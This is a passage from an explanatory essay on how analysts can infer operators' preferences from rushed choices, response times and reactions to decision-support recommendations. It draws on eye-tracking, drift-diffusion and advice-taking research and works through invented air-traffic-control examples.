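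People who satisfice are more likely to choose what they read first. About 53% of the students in the second experiment searched from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best option was low on the screen. If an operator reads this way and picks the first line, we learn only that the first action was good enough. If they pick the third, we learn that they preferred it to the first two, but nothing about the fourth. The experiment did not test an attractive first line, because the top option was always worth nothing.

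Even the inference from the third line holds only if the operator read everything above it. When the sums were short, people who searched from top to bottom chose an option at least as good as everything above it in about 92% of cases. When the sums were long, they did so in only about 58% of cases, so they had probably skipped some options.

Decision-support systems often list their highest-rated action first, and this order may also affect how much of the list people read. In an eye-tracking study of online shopping, Lu and Hutchinson (2017) found that the length of shoppers' searches changed significantly when products appeared in order of their own preferences, whether best or worst first.

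### Three seconds to choose a snack

*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with a much tighter deadline. The researchers asked 41 Caltech students to fast for three hours and rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5. The students then had three seconds to choose a snack from each of 75 sets of 4, 9 or 16, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. At the end they could eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected round, or lost $3 if they had run out of time in that round.

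| | 4 snacks | 9 snacks | 16 snacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number looked at | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose the best snack they had looked at | 76% | 73% | 69% |
| Expected if choosing at random among those | 30% | 20% | 18% |

The students were fairly good at choosing among the snacks they saw, but with 16 snacks they missed about two-thirds of them. The snacks they looked at were only slightly better than average, so the ones they missed were not mainly bad. We can therefore learn a lot about how they ranked the snacks they saw, but almost nothing about how they would have ranked the rest.

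The students became more likely to stop searching as time passed and as they found better snacks, but there was no value at which they suddenly stopped, as a strict satisficing rule would require. In the first two seconds, even a very attractive snack ended the search less than half the time.

The students looked first, and more often, at certain regions of the screen, and chose the snacks there more often. An action displayed first therefore has an advantage if people look there first, but in a grid, people need not look first at the top of the screen. Being seen first is also a disadvantage. Students chose the best snack 83% of the time if it was the last new one they had looked at, but only 38% if they had seen it four looks earlier. Reutskaja and colleagues think the students sometimes forgot where it was.

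A controller may not consider every option on a four-line menu, even though the students saw most of the snacks when there were only four. Each look at a snack took about a third of a second, which may be long enough to recognise a chocolate bar but hardly long enough to judge whether a heavy aircraft can climb in time.

### When the operator compares nothing

Experienced operators may not need to compare actions. In a chapter of Klein, Orasanu and colleagues' *Decision Making in Action* (1993), Gary Klein describes how fire commanders recognise a situation as a familiar type and know the typical response. If they have time, they imagine carrying out the response. If they foresee a problem, they modify it, or drop it and imagine the next most typical one. Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*.

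In one of his cases, a commander found a fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey apartment building. He judged that it had just started and sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They reported that it had already spread higher, and he then saw smoke under the roof. He recognised a different type of fire, stopped trying to put it out and ordered a search for residents. The commander seems never to have weighed the two plans against each other.

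In several studies of non-routine incidents or difficult cases, Klein and his colleagues counted how often people decided this way.

| Decision makers | Decisions studied | Recognition-primed |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
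| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The researchers counted a decision as a comparison if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly, so they didn't exaggerate the use of recognition by setting a high bar for comparison. Coders agreed in 87% to 94% of cases. The 80% figure is less impressive than it looks, however, because that study included trivial decisions, while the second study of fire commanders counted only non-routine ones.

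The greater weakness is that much of the evidence comes from people's later accounts of their own decisions. Klein admits that the commanders may have compared options unconsciously or given unreliable reports, but argues that the burden of proof is on those who think they did compare. That argument is reasonable in a dispute about psychology, but an analyst inferring preferences can't rely on it, because the inference requires evidence that the operator compared options.

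The commanders also had no list of actions in front of them. Klein reports that people compare options more when the information is abstract and numerical, or when they have to justify their decision. Operators whose display shows the delay and risk of each action may therefore compare options more than commanders at a fire do.

If an operator evaluates actions one at a time, we can still learn what they find acceptable. In a forest fire that Klein describes, the staff planned to move crews along a key road, realised that a small change in the wind could bring the fire across it, and switched to a less convenient road. We know from this that they found the danger on the first road unacceptable, even though they did not compare the merits of the two roads.

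With enough cases, an analyst could estimate the limit. Suppose a controller accepts actions with a risk score of up to 3 and rejects those with a score of 4 or more. The controller's limit is then between 3 and 4, but we still wouldn't know how the controller weighs risk against delay. A log of final choices would include only the accepted actions, so we could infer from it that the limit is at least 3 but not that it is below 4.

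### Recommendations that bring an action to the operator's attention

A recommendation can change a choice by making the operator notice an action. In a chapter of Cheung's *Essays on Consumer Choice and Social Preference* (2022), Cheung and Masatlioglu compare this effect with one in which the recommendation changes how people rank the options. In their models, the menu stays the same and only the set of recommended options changes.

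In the attention model, a person has a default option that they would choose without any recommendation. When the system recommends options, the person uses a fixed ranking to choose the best among those and the default. In the persuasion model, the person is aware of every option, but recommending an option can move it up their ranking.

Suppose a controller picks the climb when the system marks nothing, the northbound turn when it marks only that turn, and the climb again when it marks both. In the attention model, the second choice means the controller prefers the turn to the climb. Marking the climb as well should then make no difference, because the controller was already considering it. Attention alone therefore can't explain the three choices. The persuasion model can, if each mark makes the marked action more attractive to the controller.

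Cheung and Masatlioglu turn this into a general test. If someone makes the same choice under a small set of recommendations and under a larger set that contains it, the attention model requires the same choice under every set in between. A system that never marks more than one action can't provide the data for this test, because there is no set between marking nothing and marking one action.

Such a system can still help if the analyst knows how often operators choose each action in similar cases. The chapter also gives versions of the two models for choice frequencies, and these versions predict different results from a single mark. In this invented example, the northbound turn is marked, and the two models agree on how often controllers choose it.

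| | No mark | Mark affects attention only | Mark affects ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| Turn eastbound | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Turn northbound | 10% | 40% | 40% |

In the persuasion model, the unmarked actions lose the same proportion of their choices, so the climb remains twice as popular as the eastbound turn. In the attention model, an unmarked action loses more if it compares badly with the newly noticed one. The climb keeps three-quarters of its choices, so controllers who consider only the climb and the northbound turn choose the climb three times out of four. The eastbound turn keeps half, so controllers choose it as often as the northbound turn when they consider only those two. If the attention model is right, a recommendation therefore reveals a comparison that controllers were not making before.

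A field experiment suggests that attention can be a small part of the effect. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, for six months. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 films the site would have been most likely to recommend into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group, the researchers surveyed users about some films in the second without recommending them, and the third was a control group.

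Users watched 1.2% of the films in the control group. Being asked about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while recommendations raised it by 1.8. Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations also changed what users believed about the films, especially when they had been unsure. Attention may matter more for an operator with seconds to read a menu than for someone with months to choose a film. Even so, an analyst shouldn't assume that a recommendation only draws attention, since it may also change operators' beliefs or make them reluctant to depart from the advice.

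### Finding out what the operator considered

The most direct solution is to record which actions the operator looked at and treat only those as the available options when testing the operator's choices for consistency. Eye tracking can do this, but it needs special equipment, and someone has to match each glance to a line on the display. Alternatively, the display could hide the details of each action until the operator opens it, but this takes time that the operator may not have.

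An easier method is to let operators highlight an action before they confirm it, and log each highlight. In an experiment by Caplin and colleagues, students could change their selection but were paid only for their final choice, and they switched to a lower amount in just 8% of rounds. The highlights would therefore probably give some evidence of how the operator ranks the actions, but they would not include any action that the operator read and immediately dismissed.

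Even a complete record of an operator's glances doesn't show that the operator weighed each action. In a study by Reutskaja and colleagues, students often failed to choose the best snack if they had seen it early. People may also look more at options they already prefer. The eye-tracking study *Preference in the harried eye of the beholder* found strong correlations between how much people looked at a brand and how much they liked it, with or without time pressure.

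The second approach is to vary the menu, as Masatlioglu and colleagues' method requires. For a menu of five actions, that means showing the full menu and then four more, each without one of the actions that the operator didn't choose. The analyst needs five choices for a single conflict, and learns something only when the choice changes. This is possible in a simulator, but nobody should withhold a safe action from a working controller to see what happens. (Options that a designer deliberately leaves off the list are a separate problem.)

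Operators may also read different lines of the same menu on different days. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) allows for this by treating the set of options a person considers as random. It assumes only that removing an option can't make a person less likely to consider any particular set of the others. The analyst needs repeated choices from varied menus, made by one person or by a group of people who share the same ranking. Because the assumption is weak, the data may still fit many rankings.

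*Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that an option never gets less attention when the menu gets shorter, which makes some comparisons simple. Suppose a controller turns the eastbound aircraft in 30% of cases when all three actions are on the menu, but in only 20% when the only other option is the climb. A controller who preferred the turn to the climb would pick it from the shorter menu whenever they noticed it, which would be at least 30% of the time. Since this controller picks it less often than that, they must prefer the climb.

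Comparing menus requires many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 290 cases with each menu. One controller is unlikely to see the same conflict that often, so the analyst would have to combine similar cases, or combine controllers and assume that they share a ranking.

*Attention Overload* also includes a model for lists that lets people rank options differently. It assumes that anyone who considers an option has considered everything above it, and that people always consider both options when there are only two. The first assumption suits short, simple menus, but Caplin and colleagues' results with long sums suggest that people skip lines when each one takes effort to understand. Checking the first assumption with an eye tracker on a small sample of cases would be sensible before applying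 the model to a whole log.

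## How time limits add noise, and what response times reveal

An operator who has read every action on the menu may still choose differently in two identical cases. The consistency tests count such a reversal as a contradiction, but *random utility* models treat it as noise. In these models, a person values each option at its true value plus a random error and picks the option with the highest total. The error can represent a misread number, a passing mood, or differences between people whose choices the analyst has pooled.

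A common version for two actions, the logit model, gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × d))

where d is A's value minus B's and k measures how closely the choices follow the values. If k is zero, the choice is a coin toss. If k is very large, the person almost always picks the better action.

We can use the model to judge how seriously to take a hurried choice. In the earlier example, two careful choices implied a weight on risk between 3 and 5, but the controller then hurriedly picked an action with a delay of 3 and a risk of 5 over one with a delay of 9 and a risk of 2. The chosen action was worse by 6 minutes if the true weight is 4, but better by 1.5 minutes if it is 1.5. The table shows how likely the choice is in each case, for two invented values of k.

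| | If the weight is 4 | If the weight is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful controller (k = 0.5) | 5% | 68% |
| Hurried controller (k = 0.1) | 35% | 54% |

A careful controller would be about 14 times as likely to make this choice with the lower weight as with the higher one, so the choice would be strong evidence for the lower weight. A hurried controller would be only about 1.5 times as likely, so the two careful choices should count for much more. The analyst can still use the hurried choice, but needs to know how much noise haste adds.

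### How a deadline lowers the boundaries

The *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, explains why haste adds noise. It describes a choice between two actions as a running total of evidence that starts at zero, rises when the evidence favours the first action and falls when it favours the second. The total's average rate of change, the *drift* v, increases with the first action's advantage over the second and is negative if the second is better. Random fluctuations also move the total up and down. The person chooses the first action if the total reaches an upper boundary a, and the second if it reaches the lower boundary −a. The response time is the time the total takes to reach a boundary, plus the time for reading the display and pressing a button.

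When the fluctuations have a standard size of 1, two formulas follow, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*:

- The probability of choosing the first action is 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)).
- The average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av), or a² if the drift is zero.

Suppose the drift is 0.5 and one unit of time is ten seconds.

| Boundaries | Chooses the better action | Average decision time |
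|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 88% | 30 seconds |
| +1 and −1 | 73% | 9 seconds |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 62% | 2.4 seconds |

A controller with a limit of twenty seconds can't keep the boundaries at 2, because the average decision would take thirty. If the controller lowers them to meet the deadline, each decision uses less evidence and the choices move towards 50%, even though the controller's preference is the same in all three rows.

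The choice formula is the logit model again, with 2av in place of k × d. Choices therefore depend only on the product of the boundary and the drift, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. If a controller's share of better choices falls from 73% to 62%, an analyst can't tell from that alone whether the controller became less cautious or came to see the two actions as closer in value.

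### Noise or different values

Haste could also change the values themselves, for example by making a controller more anxious to avoid a bad outcome. An analyst can distinguish this from noise when the actions differ in both delay and risk. Suppose in careful choices, each extra minute of delay lowers k × d in the logit formula by 0.2 and each extra point of risk lowers it by 0.8, making a point of risk worth four minutes. If the figures for hurried choices are 0.1 and 0.4, the controller's choices have become noisier, but a point of risk is still worth four minutes. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, a point of risk is worth only two minutes, and the values appear to have changed.

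Besides choosing less consistently or having different risk preferences, people under time pressure may switch strategy. Sebastian Olschewski and Jörg Rieskamp include this third possibility in the title of their 2021 paper on time pressure and risk taking. A controller who normally weighs delay against risk might, in a hurry, look only at the risk. The choices would then suggest an enormous weight on risk, although the controller had only run out of time to consider the delay.

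In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) tested the effect of a deadline on 176 students in Amsterdam. Each student chose between pairs of gambles with a limit of either 60 seconds or 4 seconds per choice. The short limit cut the typical decision time from about 6 seconds to just over 2. Some pairs consisted of a gamble and a sure amount equal to its expected value, such as an even chance of winning €20 or nothing against a sure €10. Other pairs had the same structure but involved losses.

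| Chose the sure amount | 60-second limit | 4-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 73.9% | 71.7% |
| Losses | 46.7% | 60.1% |

If haste only added noise, both percentages should move towards 50% but not past it. The small fall for gains is not statistically significant, and the figure for losses went well past 50% (p = 0.007 for the difference between the time limits). Kocher and colleagues therefore reject the idea that choices became more random. They report the same pattern for gains and losses from two experiments in the version published in 2013.

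But other results in the 2011 paper do look like noise. In one task, students made seven choices on a single screen, and the riskier gamble got better with each line. A consistent person switches to it at most once. Ten people were inconsistent enough to be left out of the analysis, and nine of them were under time pressure.

Another set of pairs mixed gains and losses. In some, the gamble with the lower expected payoff let the students avoid a possible loss, and in others it offered the only chance of a gain. Half of the students also saw the expected payoffs on the screen.

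| Chose the lower expected payoff | 60-second limit | 4-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid a possible loss | 47% | 59% |
| The same, expected payoffs shown | 31% | 53% |
| To get a possible gain | 28% | 47% |
| The same, expected payoffs shown | 10% | 41% |

Kocher and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes people both more averse to losses and keener on gains. They suggest that people in a hurry look mainly at the chance of breaking even. That may be right, but noise alone would produce most of these shifts, since all four figures end within ten points of 50%, and the two that end above 50% are less than two standard errors from it. The break-even explanation also fails for the pure losses, because the hurried students chose the gamble less often even though it offered the only chance of losing nothing.

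The result for losses is the hardest to attribute to noise, but lower boundaries could produce even this result if people start out leaning towards the sure amount. The drift-diffusion model represents this lean as a starting point above zero. Suppose the starting point is 0.15, and the drift is 0.36 towards the sure amount for gains and 0.22 away from it for losses. With boundaries at 1 and −1, the model predicts that people choose the sure amount 73.8% of the time for gains and 46.7% for losses. Halving only the boundaries changes these figures to 72.8% and 59.9%, very close to the students' choices under time pressure.

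This fit is weak evidence for the model, because three parameters were adjusted to match only four percentages. But it shows that time pressure can move choices across the 50% line without changing how people value the outcomes. The lean matters more when the boundaries are closer, because less evidence is then needed to reach the boundary on that side.

Two experiments tested whether other kinds of strain make people violate the generalized axiom. Andreas Drichoutis and Rodolfo Nayga (2020), in *Economic Rationality under Cognitive Load*, had people memorise a number while they divided budgets. The load made them worse at reasoning problems but no less consistent in their choices. Elena Cettolin, Patricio Dalton and colleagues (2020), in *Cortisol Meets GARP*, stressed people by having them put a hand in very cold water, and also found no loss of consistency.

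These results are reassuring about operators who are stressed or have a lot on their minds, but load and stress are different from a deadline. An operator who has to remember a number can still take as long as usual to decide. An operator's values can also change without affecting their consistency score, since someone who cared only about risk would pass every consistency test.

### Inferring a preference from fast and slow choices

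So far we have assumed logit noise, under which the action the operator chooses more often is the one they value more. But if the noise can take any form, we can't infer from choice frequencies which option a person values more on average, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell*.

Suppose a controller's judgement of the same conflict varies from day to day. On 60% of days the climb seems better than the turn by 1 unit, and on the other 40% the turn seems better by 3. The controller chooses the climb on most days but values the turn more on average, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units.

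Such lopsided noise can easily arise in choices under risk. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone whose attitude to risk varies and who chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20. This person takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility because it seems far better to them when they are more willing to take risks.

Response times can expose the problem. People generally choose faster when one option seems much better than the other, so the controller's turns should be quicker than the climbs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a criterion. Suppose a person chooses x over y with probability p, which is above one half. Then x is at least as good as y, whatever the distribution of the noise, if at every time t

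share of y-choices made by t ≤ p/(1 − p) × share of x-choices made by t.

Say p is 0.6, so that p/(1 − p) is 1.5, and the person made 30% of their x-choices within two seconds. The limit for y is then 45%. The data pass at two seconds if the person made 40% of their y-choices by that time, and fail if the person made 60% of them.

Whole numbers make the reason easier to see. Suppose that out of 100 choices, 60 are x and 40 are y. In the first case, 18 of the x choices and 16 of the y choices took two seconds or less. In the second, 18 of the x choices and 24 of the y choices did. The criterion requires that at least as many x choices as y choices fall within any time limit we pick.

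The proof assumes that a bigger perceived gap in value always means a faster choice, so the choices made within two seconds are those where the gap was above a certain size. If x is never behind, gaps above any given size favour x at least as often as y, so the average gap can't favour y. The analyst doesn't need to know which response time corresponds to which gap.

Random delays don't matter much either. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data that pass the criterion still pass after unrelated noise lengthens or shortens the response times. For example, a radio call that interrupts a controller is harmless if it is equally likely whichever action the controller is about to choose.

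If the data fail the criterion, we can't conclude that y is better. That would require y to be ahead at every cutoff time, including the end, when x leads by 60 to 40. The criterion can therefore confirm that the more frequent choice is better or leave the question open, but it can never favor the less frequent one.

In standard models, the criterion usually identifies a preference. It recovers the right one from any data generated by a logit model in which a bigger utility gap means a faster choice, or by a drift-diffusion model that starts at zero. An analyst who uses it therefore loses nothing if those models are right, and avoids some mistakes if the noise is asymmetric.

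If we assume that the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two actions that were never offered together. Suppose a controller chooses the climb over the northbound turn in 80% of cases, and over the eastbound turn equally often, so the choice frequencies can't rank the two turns. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that we can rank them by comparing the (1 − p)/p percentiles of the response times for choosing the climb, where p is the share of cases in which it was chosen. Here that is the 25th percentile. If it is six seconds against the northbound turn and four against the eastbound one, the controller's preference for the climb is weaker against the northbound turn, so the controller prefers the northbound turn to the eastbound one. Comparing average times could give the wrong answer.

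All of this requires many repetitions of the same choice. If the analyst pools data from several controllers to get enough repetitions, the conclusion is about the average of their valuations. The method also handles only two options at a time.

### How strongly someone prefers an action

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, asked how much individual response times reveal about real people. In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to take a bet with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Forty-four refused. We can't tell from that choice alone which of them were more averse to losses, but those who refused faster tended to be more loss-averse over the full 30 decisions, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted, at 0.41, but with so few people it was not statistically significant.

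Slow choices were also less reliable. In two experiments, people faced every decision twice. When they chose between $25 now and more money later, their first choice took a median of 1.36 seconds if they later reversed it and 1.17 seconds if they repeated it. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. An analyst could therefore give less weight to an operator's slow choices, at least when the menus are similar.

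Konovalov and Krajbich estimated people's preferences without looking at what they chose. They took the slowest tenth of each person's decisions, reasoning that people rarely take long unless the options are nearly equal. For each of these decisions, they calculated the preference that would make the two options tie, and they averaged the results. For a controller, this would mean finding the weight on risk at which the two actions in each slow decision would tie.

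The estimates from response times correlated with estimates from choices at between 0.44 and 0.71. The correlation was highest for choices between money now and money later, which people had only three seconds to make. A tight deadline therefore doesn't necessarily eliminate the information in response times.

An operator's response time may be harder to interpret than those in these experiments, where most decisions took between one and three seconds. If a controller takes eleven seconds to choose from a menu of three actions, much of that time may be spent reading. Konovalov and Krajbich also acknowledge that a long response time can mean careful thought instead of indifference, so researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same delay.

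Researchers who train AI systems on people's choices have also begun to use response times. Li and colleagues score each choice as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, then divide the average score by the average decision time. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals v/a, the drift divided by the boundary. The ratio helps most when people nearly always choose the same option, because decision times still show how easy the choice was.

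A deadline distorts the ratio, however. In the earlier table, the controller with boundaries at 1 has an average score of 0.46 and an average time of 0.92 units, for a ratio of 0.5. With boundaries at 0.5, both averages are about 0.245, so the ratio is 1. The controller's preference looks twice as strong, although only the amount of evidence the controller waited for has changed. This isn't a problem for Li and colleagues, who want to rank options for one person with a fixed boundary, but it would be a problem for anyone comparing hurried and unhurried operators.

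Using choices alone produces the opposite error. Half the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better action equals a × v, which falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the boundaries halve. Multiplying this by the ratio cancels the boundary and leaves v², which is 0.25 in both cases, so the drift is 0.5 in both. If the model holds, an analyst who also has response times can therefore tell whether haste lowered a controller's boundaries or changed the controller's preference, which isn't possible with choices alone.

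Echenique and colleagues study data from many anonymous people who each make only a few choices. If their preferences differ, a model fitted to the choices alone can favour an option that most people like slightly over one that a minority like much more. Adding response times lets their method recover the average preference. On samples of 5,000 choices between money now and money later, its estimates had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of 98 people's individual estimates, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. (A value of 1 means that two sets of weights are in the same proportion.) The improvement is small, and the method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which would be false if some controllers were cautious and others hasty.

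Other recent work focuses more on making the methods practical. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, devised a training method in which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the estimated preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of how strong each preference is, though it acknowledges that the link is complicated. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a system can't always adapt to a new person's preferences from choices alone, but can if it also has response times.

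### When the operator leans towards the recommended action

Li and colleagues, Echenique and colleagues, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation* all assume that the running total of evidence starts midway between the boundaries. If the display marks one action as recommended, the operator's total may start closer to that action's boundary.

Suppose the upper boundary represents the recommended action and a controller slightly prefers the other action, so the drift is −0.2. This value is invented.

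| | Boundaries | Start | Chooses the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | +1 and −1 | 0 | 40% |
| Lean | +1 and −1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Lean and haste | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 71% |

The lean turns a minority choice into a majority one, and haste makes this worse. As the boundaries come down, the start stays halfway between the midpoint and the upper boundary, so the share of choices that end at the upper boundary moves towards 75%, rather than the 50% it would approach without a lean. The controller's actual preference therefore matters less and less.

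Response times don't correct the error. With boundaries at 1 and a unit of ten seconds, the controller takes an average of 5.7 seconds to choose the recommended action and 12.4 seconds to choose the other. Whatever the time limit, the controller chooses the recommended action more often, so the criterion implies a preference for it, although the controller actually prefers the alternative. The ratio that Li and colleagues use is 0.43 in favour of the recommended action, but the true value is 0.2 against it.

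The criterion fails because it assumes that the speed of a choice depends only on the size of the perceived value gap, and in the same way for both actions. Here, the controller chooses the recommended action quickly because there is less distance to cover, but under the theorem that speed implies a large value gap. Practice can also make people accept advice quickly.

Data from one pair of actions also can't show that the assumption is false. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a random utility model with their link between gap and speed can reproduce any pattern of choices and response times for a single pair. The model would fit this controller's data perfectly and still give the wrong preference.

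The longer a decision takes, the less the starting point matters. In this example, the controller picks the recommended action in 77% of decisions that take less than ten seconds but in only 41% of those that take longer, almost the same as the rate without a lean. Konovalov and Krajbich likewise mention a biased start as one reason people's slow choices are more often inconsistent with their other choices.

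A stricter version of the criterion detects this by requiring x to be at least as likely as y among the choices made *at* each moment, instead of among all those made so far. This controller's data fail that test after about seven seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that data from a logit model always pass it, so a failure is a reason to suspect a lean, though other kinds of noise can also cause a failure. Time pressure removes the slow choices that the test needs. If the display cut the controller off at seven seconds, the remaining data would pass.

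A better remedy is to vary which action the system marks. If the system marked the other action instead, and the controller leaned toward the mark just as strongly, the controller would choose the first action only 18% of the time. If each action were marked equally often, the controller would choose the first action about 43% of the time overall, and the criterion would correctly favor the alternative. This has to be done in a simulator, because on a working display half of the marks would be on the action that the system ranks lower.

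## How a recommendation shifts the choice

Changing which action the system recommends shows how far the recommendation moves an operator's choices, but not why. Suppose a controller would have climbed the northbound aircraft, but turns it because the system recommends the turn. The controller may think the system has detected something they missed. They may still favour the climb, but fear being blamed if it fails after the system recommended the turn. Or they may be glad to avoid comparing the actions.

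If the recommendation changed the controller's beliefs, the turn is the better action by the controller's own values, and the choice is good evidence of those values. If the controller feared blame, the choice reflects a concern unrelated to delay or risk to the flights. If the controller skipped the comparison, we learn very little from the choice. A lean towards the recommended action, like the one in the drift-diffusion model, could have any of these causes.

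### Advice as evidence

Suppose the controller thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the aircraft will climb slowly, and is willing to choose the climb as long as that probability is no higher than 0.25. The system recommends the turn in 80% of the cases where a climb would go badly and in 30% of the cases where it would go well.

In 100 cases like this one, the climb would go badly in 20, and the system would recommend the turn in 16 of those. It would also recommend the turn in 24 of the other 80. So the climb would go badly in 16 of the 40 cases where the system recommends the turn. When the controller sees that recommendation, they should raise their probability that the climb would go badly from 0.2 to 0.4, and turn.

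The recommendation contained useful information, so the controller wasn't biased in letting it change the choice. An analyst who relied on the controller's original estimate, a probability of 0.2, would wrongly conclude from the turn that the controller considers a failed climb more than four times as bad as a needless turn. This controller considers it only three times as bad.

For numerical estimates, researchers often measure the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the gap between it and their original estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that a weight of 50% is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. Averaging two equally accurate estimates cancels out some of their errors. People typically give advice a weight of only about 30%, so following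 it more closely can improve their estimates.

A recommendation biases operators only if they follow it more than its accuracy justifies. To show that they do, an analyst needs to know how accurate the system is, how accurate the operators are without it, and how often both make the same mistakes.

### When departing from the advice is costly

Under the threshold rule, an operator takes the risky action if the probability of a bad outcome is at most c_I / (c_I + c_II). McLaughlin and Spiess add a cost for deviating from the recommendation. In their main model, the operator bears this cost only when the deviation turns out to be a mistake. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice gets into trouble only if the defendant then commits a crime.

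Let d be the deviation cost. If the system recommends the risky action, needlessly playing safe costs c_I + d, and the threshold rises to

(c_I + d) / (c_I + d + c_II).

If the system recommends the safe action, a risky action that goes badly costs c_II + d, and the threshold falls to

c_I / (c_I + c_II + d).

In the earlier example, a needless turn cost 1 and a failed climb cost 3. With a deviation cost of 1, an observer who ignores that cost draws these conclusions:

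| Recommended action | Controller's threshold | Cost ratio the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 3 |
| Climb | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Turn | 0.20 | 4 |

The controller's values are the same in all three rows, but the controller seems much more tolerant of risk when the system recommends the climb. An analyst who knows both lower thresholds can at least conclude that the true ratio is between 1.5 and 4, because a deviation cost always pushes the choice towards the recommended action.

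To narrow this range, the analyst needs to know where the penalty comes from. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that some of it comes from institutions. A doctor who departs from accepted practice and harms a patient risks a malpractice suit, while one who orders an unnecessary test faces little outcry. Similarly, a judge who jails a defendant against the algorithm's advice is unlikely to be criticized, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. If needless caution never attracts blame, the threshold is correct whenever the system recommends the risky action, so the analyst can rely on those cases.

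The deviation cost could also come from loss aversion. Operators would compare the outcome with what the recommended action would have achieved, and losses would count more than gains. If losses count twice as much, the deviation cost is 1 for a needless turn and 3 for a failed climb. The observer then infers a ratio of 1.5 when the system recommends the climb and 6 when it recommends the turn. The first is half the true ratio and the second is double, so their geometric mean is the true ratio, 3.

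McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat penalty for any departure from the recommendation, whether or not it is a mistake. This might apply if the controller has to type a justification every time. With a flat penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.50 when the system recommends the climb and zero when it recommends the turn. The observer would infer a ratio of 1 from the first threshold, and would conclude from the second that the controller never accepts any risk of a failed climb.

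Easy cases can help distinguish the two kinds of penalty. Operators who face a flat penalty for departing from the advice may follow it even when they know it is wrong, while those penalized only for mistakes will depart from it whenever they are sure it is wrong.

### Beliefs and costs together

A recommendation can change the controller's beliefs and threshold at the same time. We can calculate both effects in an example from McLaughlin and Spiess. The controller and the system each have a private warning score, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In our case, the climb goes badly if the two scores add up to 1 or more. The system recommends the turn if its score is above one half, and otherwise recommends the climb.

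Without advice, the probability that the climb goes badly equals the controller's own score, so the controller climbs at scores up to 0.25. With advice, the highest score at which the controller climbs is as follows.

| | No advice | System recommends the climb | System recommends the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deviation cost | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Deviation cost of 1 for mistakes | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

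Most of the shift comes from the information the recommendation gives the controller. Even with no deviation cost and no error by the controller, an observer who treated the controller's own score as the controller's final belief would infer a cost ratio of 0.6 when the system recommends the climb and 7 when it recommends the turn. The true ratio is 3.

There is some evidence that both effects occur in practice. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Alex Albright's (2023) research on bail decisions, which isolated the effect of the recommendation itself and found that it changed how judges weigh risks.

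Deviation costs make decisions worse because they lead operators to discard what they know. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that giving a recommendation can even be worse than giving none. They suggest that the system withhold its recommendation when it is least certain which action is better. This would also help an analyst, because operators would have no recommendation to depart from in those cases. But operators can infer from a missing recommendation that the case was difficult for the system, and the analyst would have to account for that when estimating their beliefs.

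### When the recommendation saves effort

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) studies default options, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan. In one of its models, people keep the default unless choosing for themselves is worth the mental effort. Operators may treat a recommended action the same way.

Suppose the climb is better than the recommended turn by 0.5 units, but comparing the two would take time worth 0.8 units. A controller with a rough idea of what is at stake will accept the turn without comparing. In this model, an override is therefore stronger evidence than an acceptance, because it shows that the controller prefers the climb by more than the value of the time needed to compare. An acceptance could mean that the controller prefers the turn or that the difference was too small to justify comparing. A tight deadline makes that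 time more valuable, so we learn less from hurried acceptances.

In a simulator, an analyst could separate the three effects by changing one thing at a time. If operators are learning from the advice, they should follow it less when they know the system is less accurate. If they fear blame, they should go against it more when nobody reviews their choices. If they are saving effort, a simpler display should make them rely on it less.

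### Finding the operators whom the recommendation does not move

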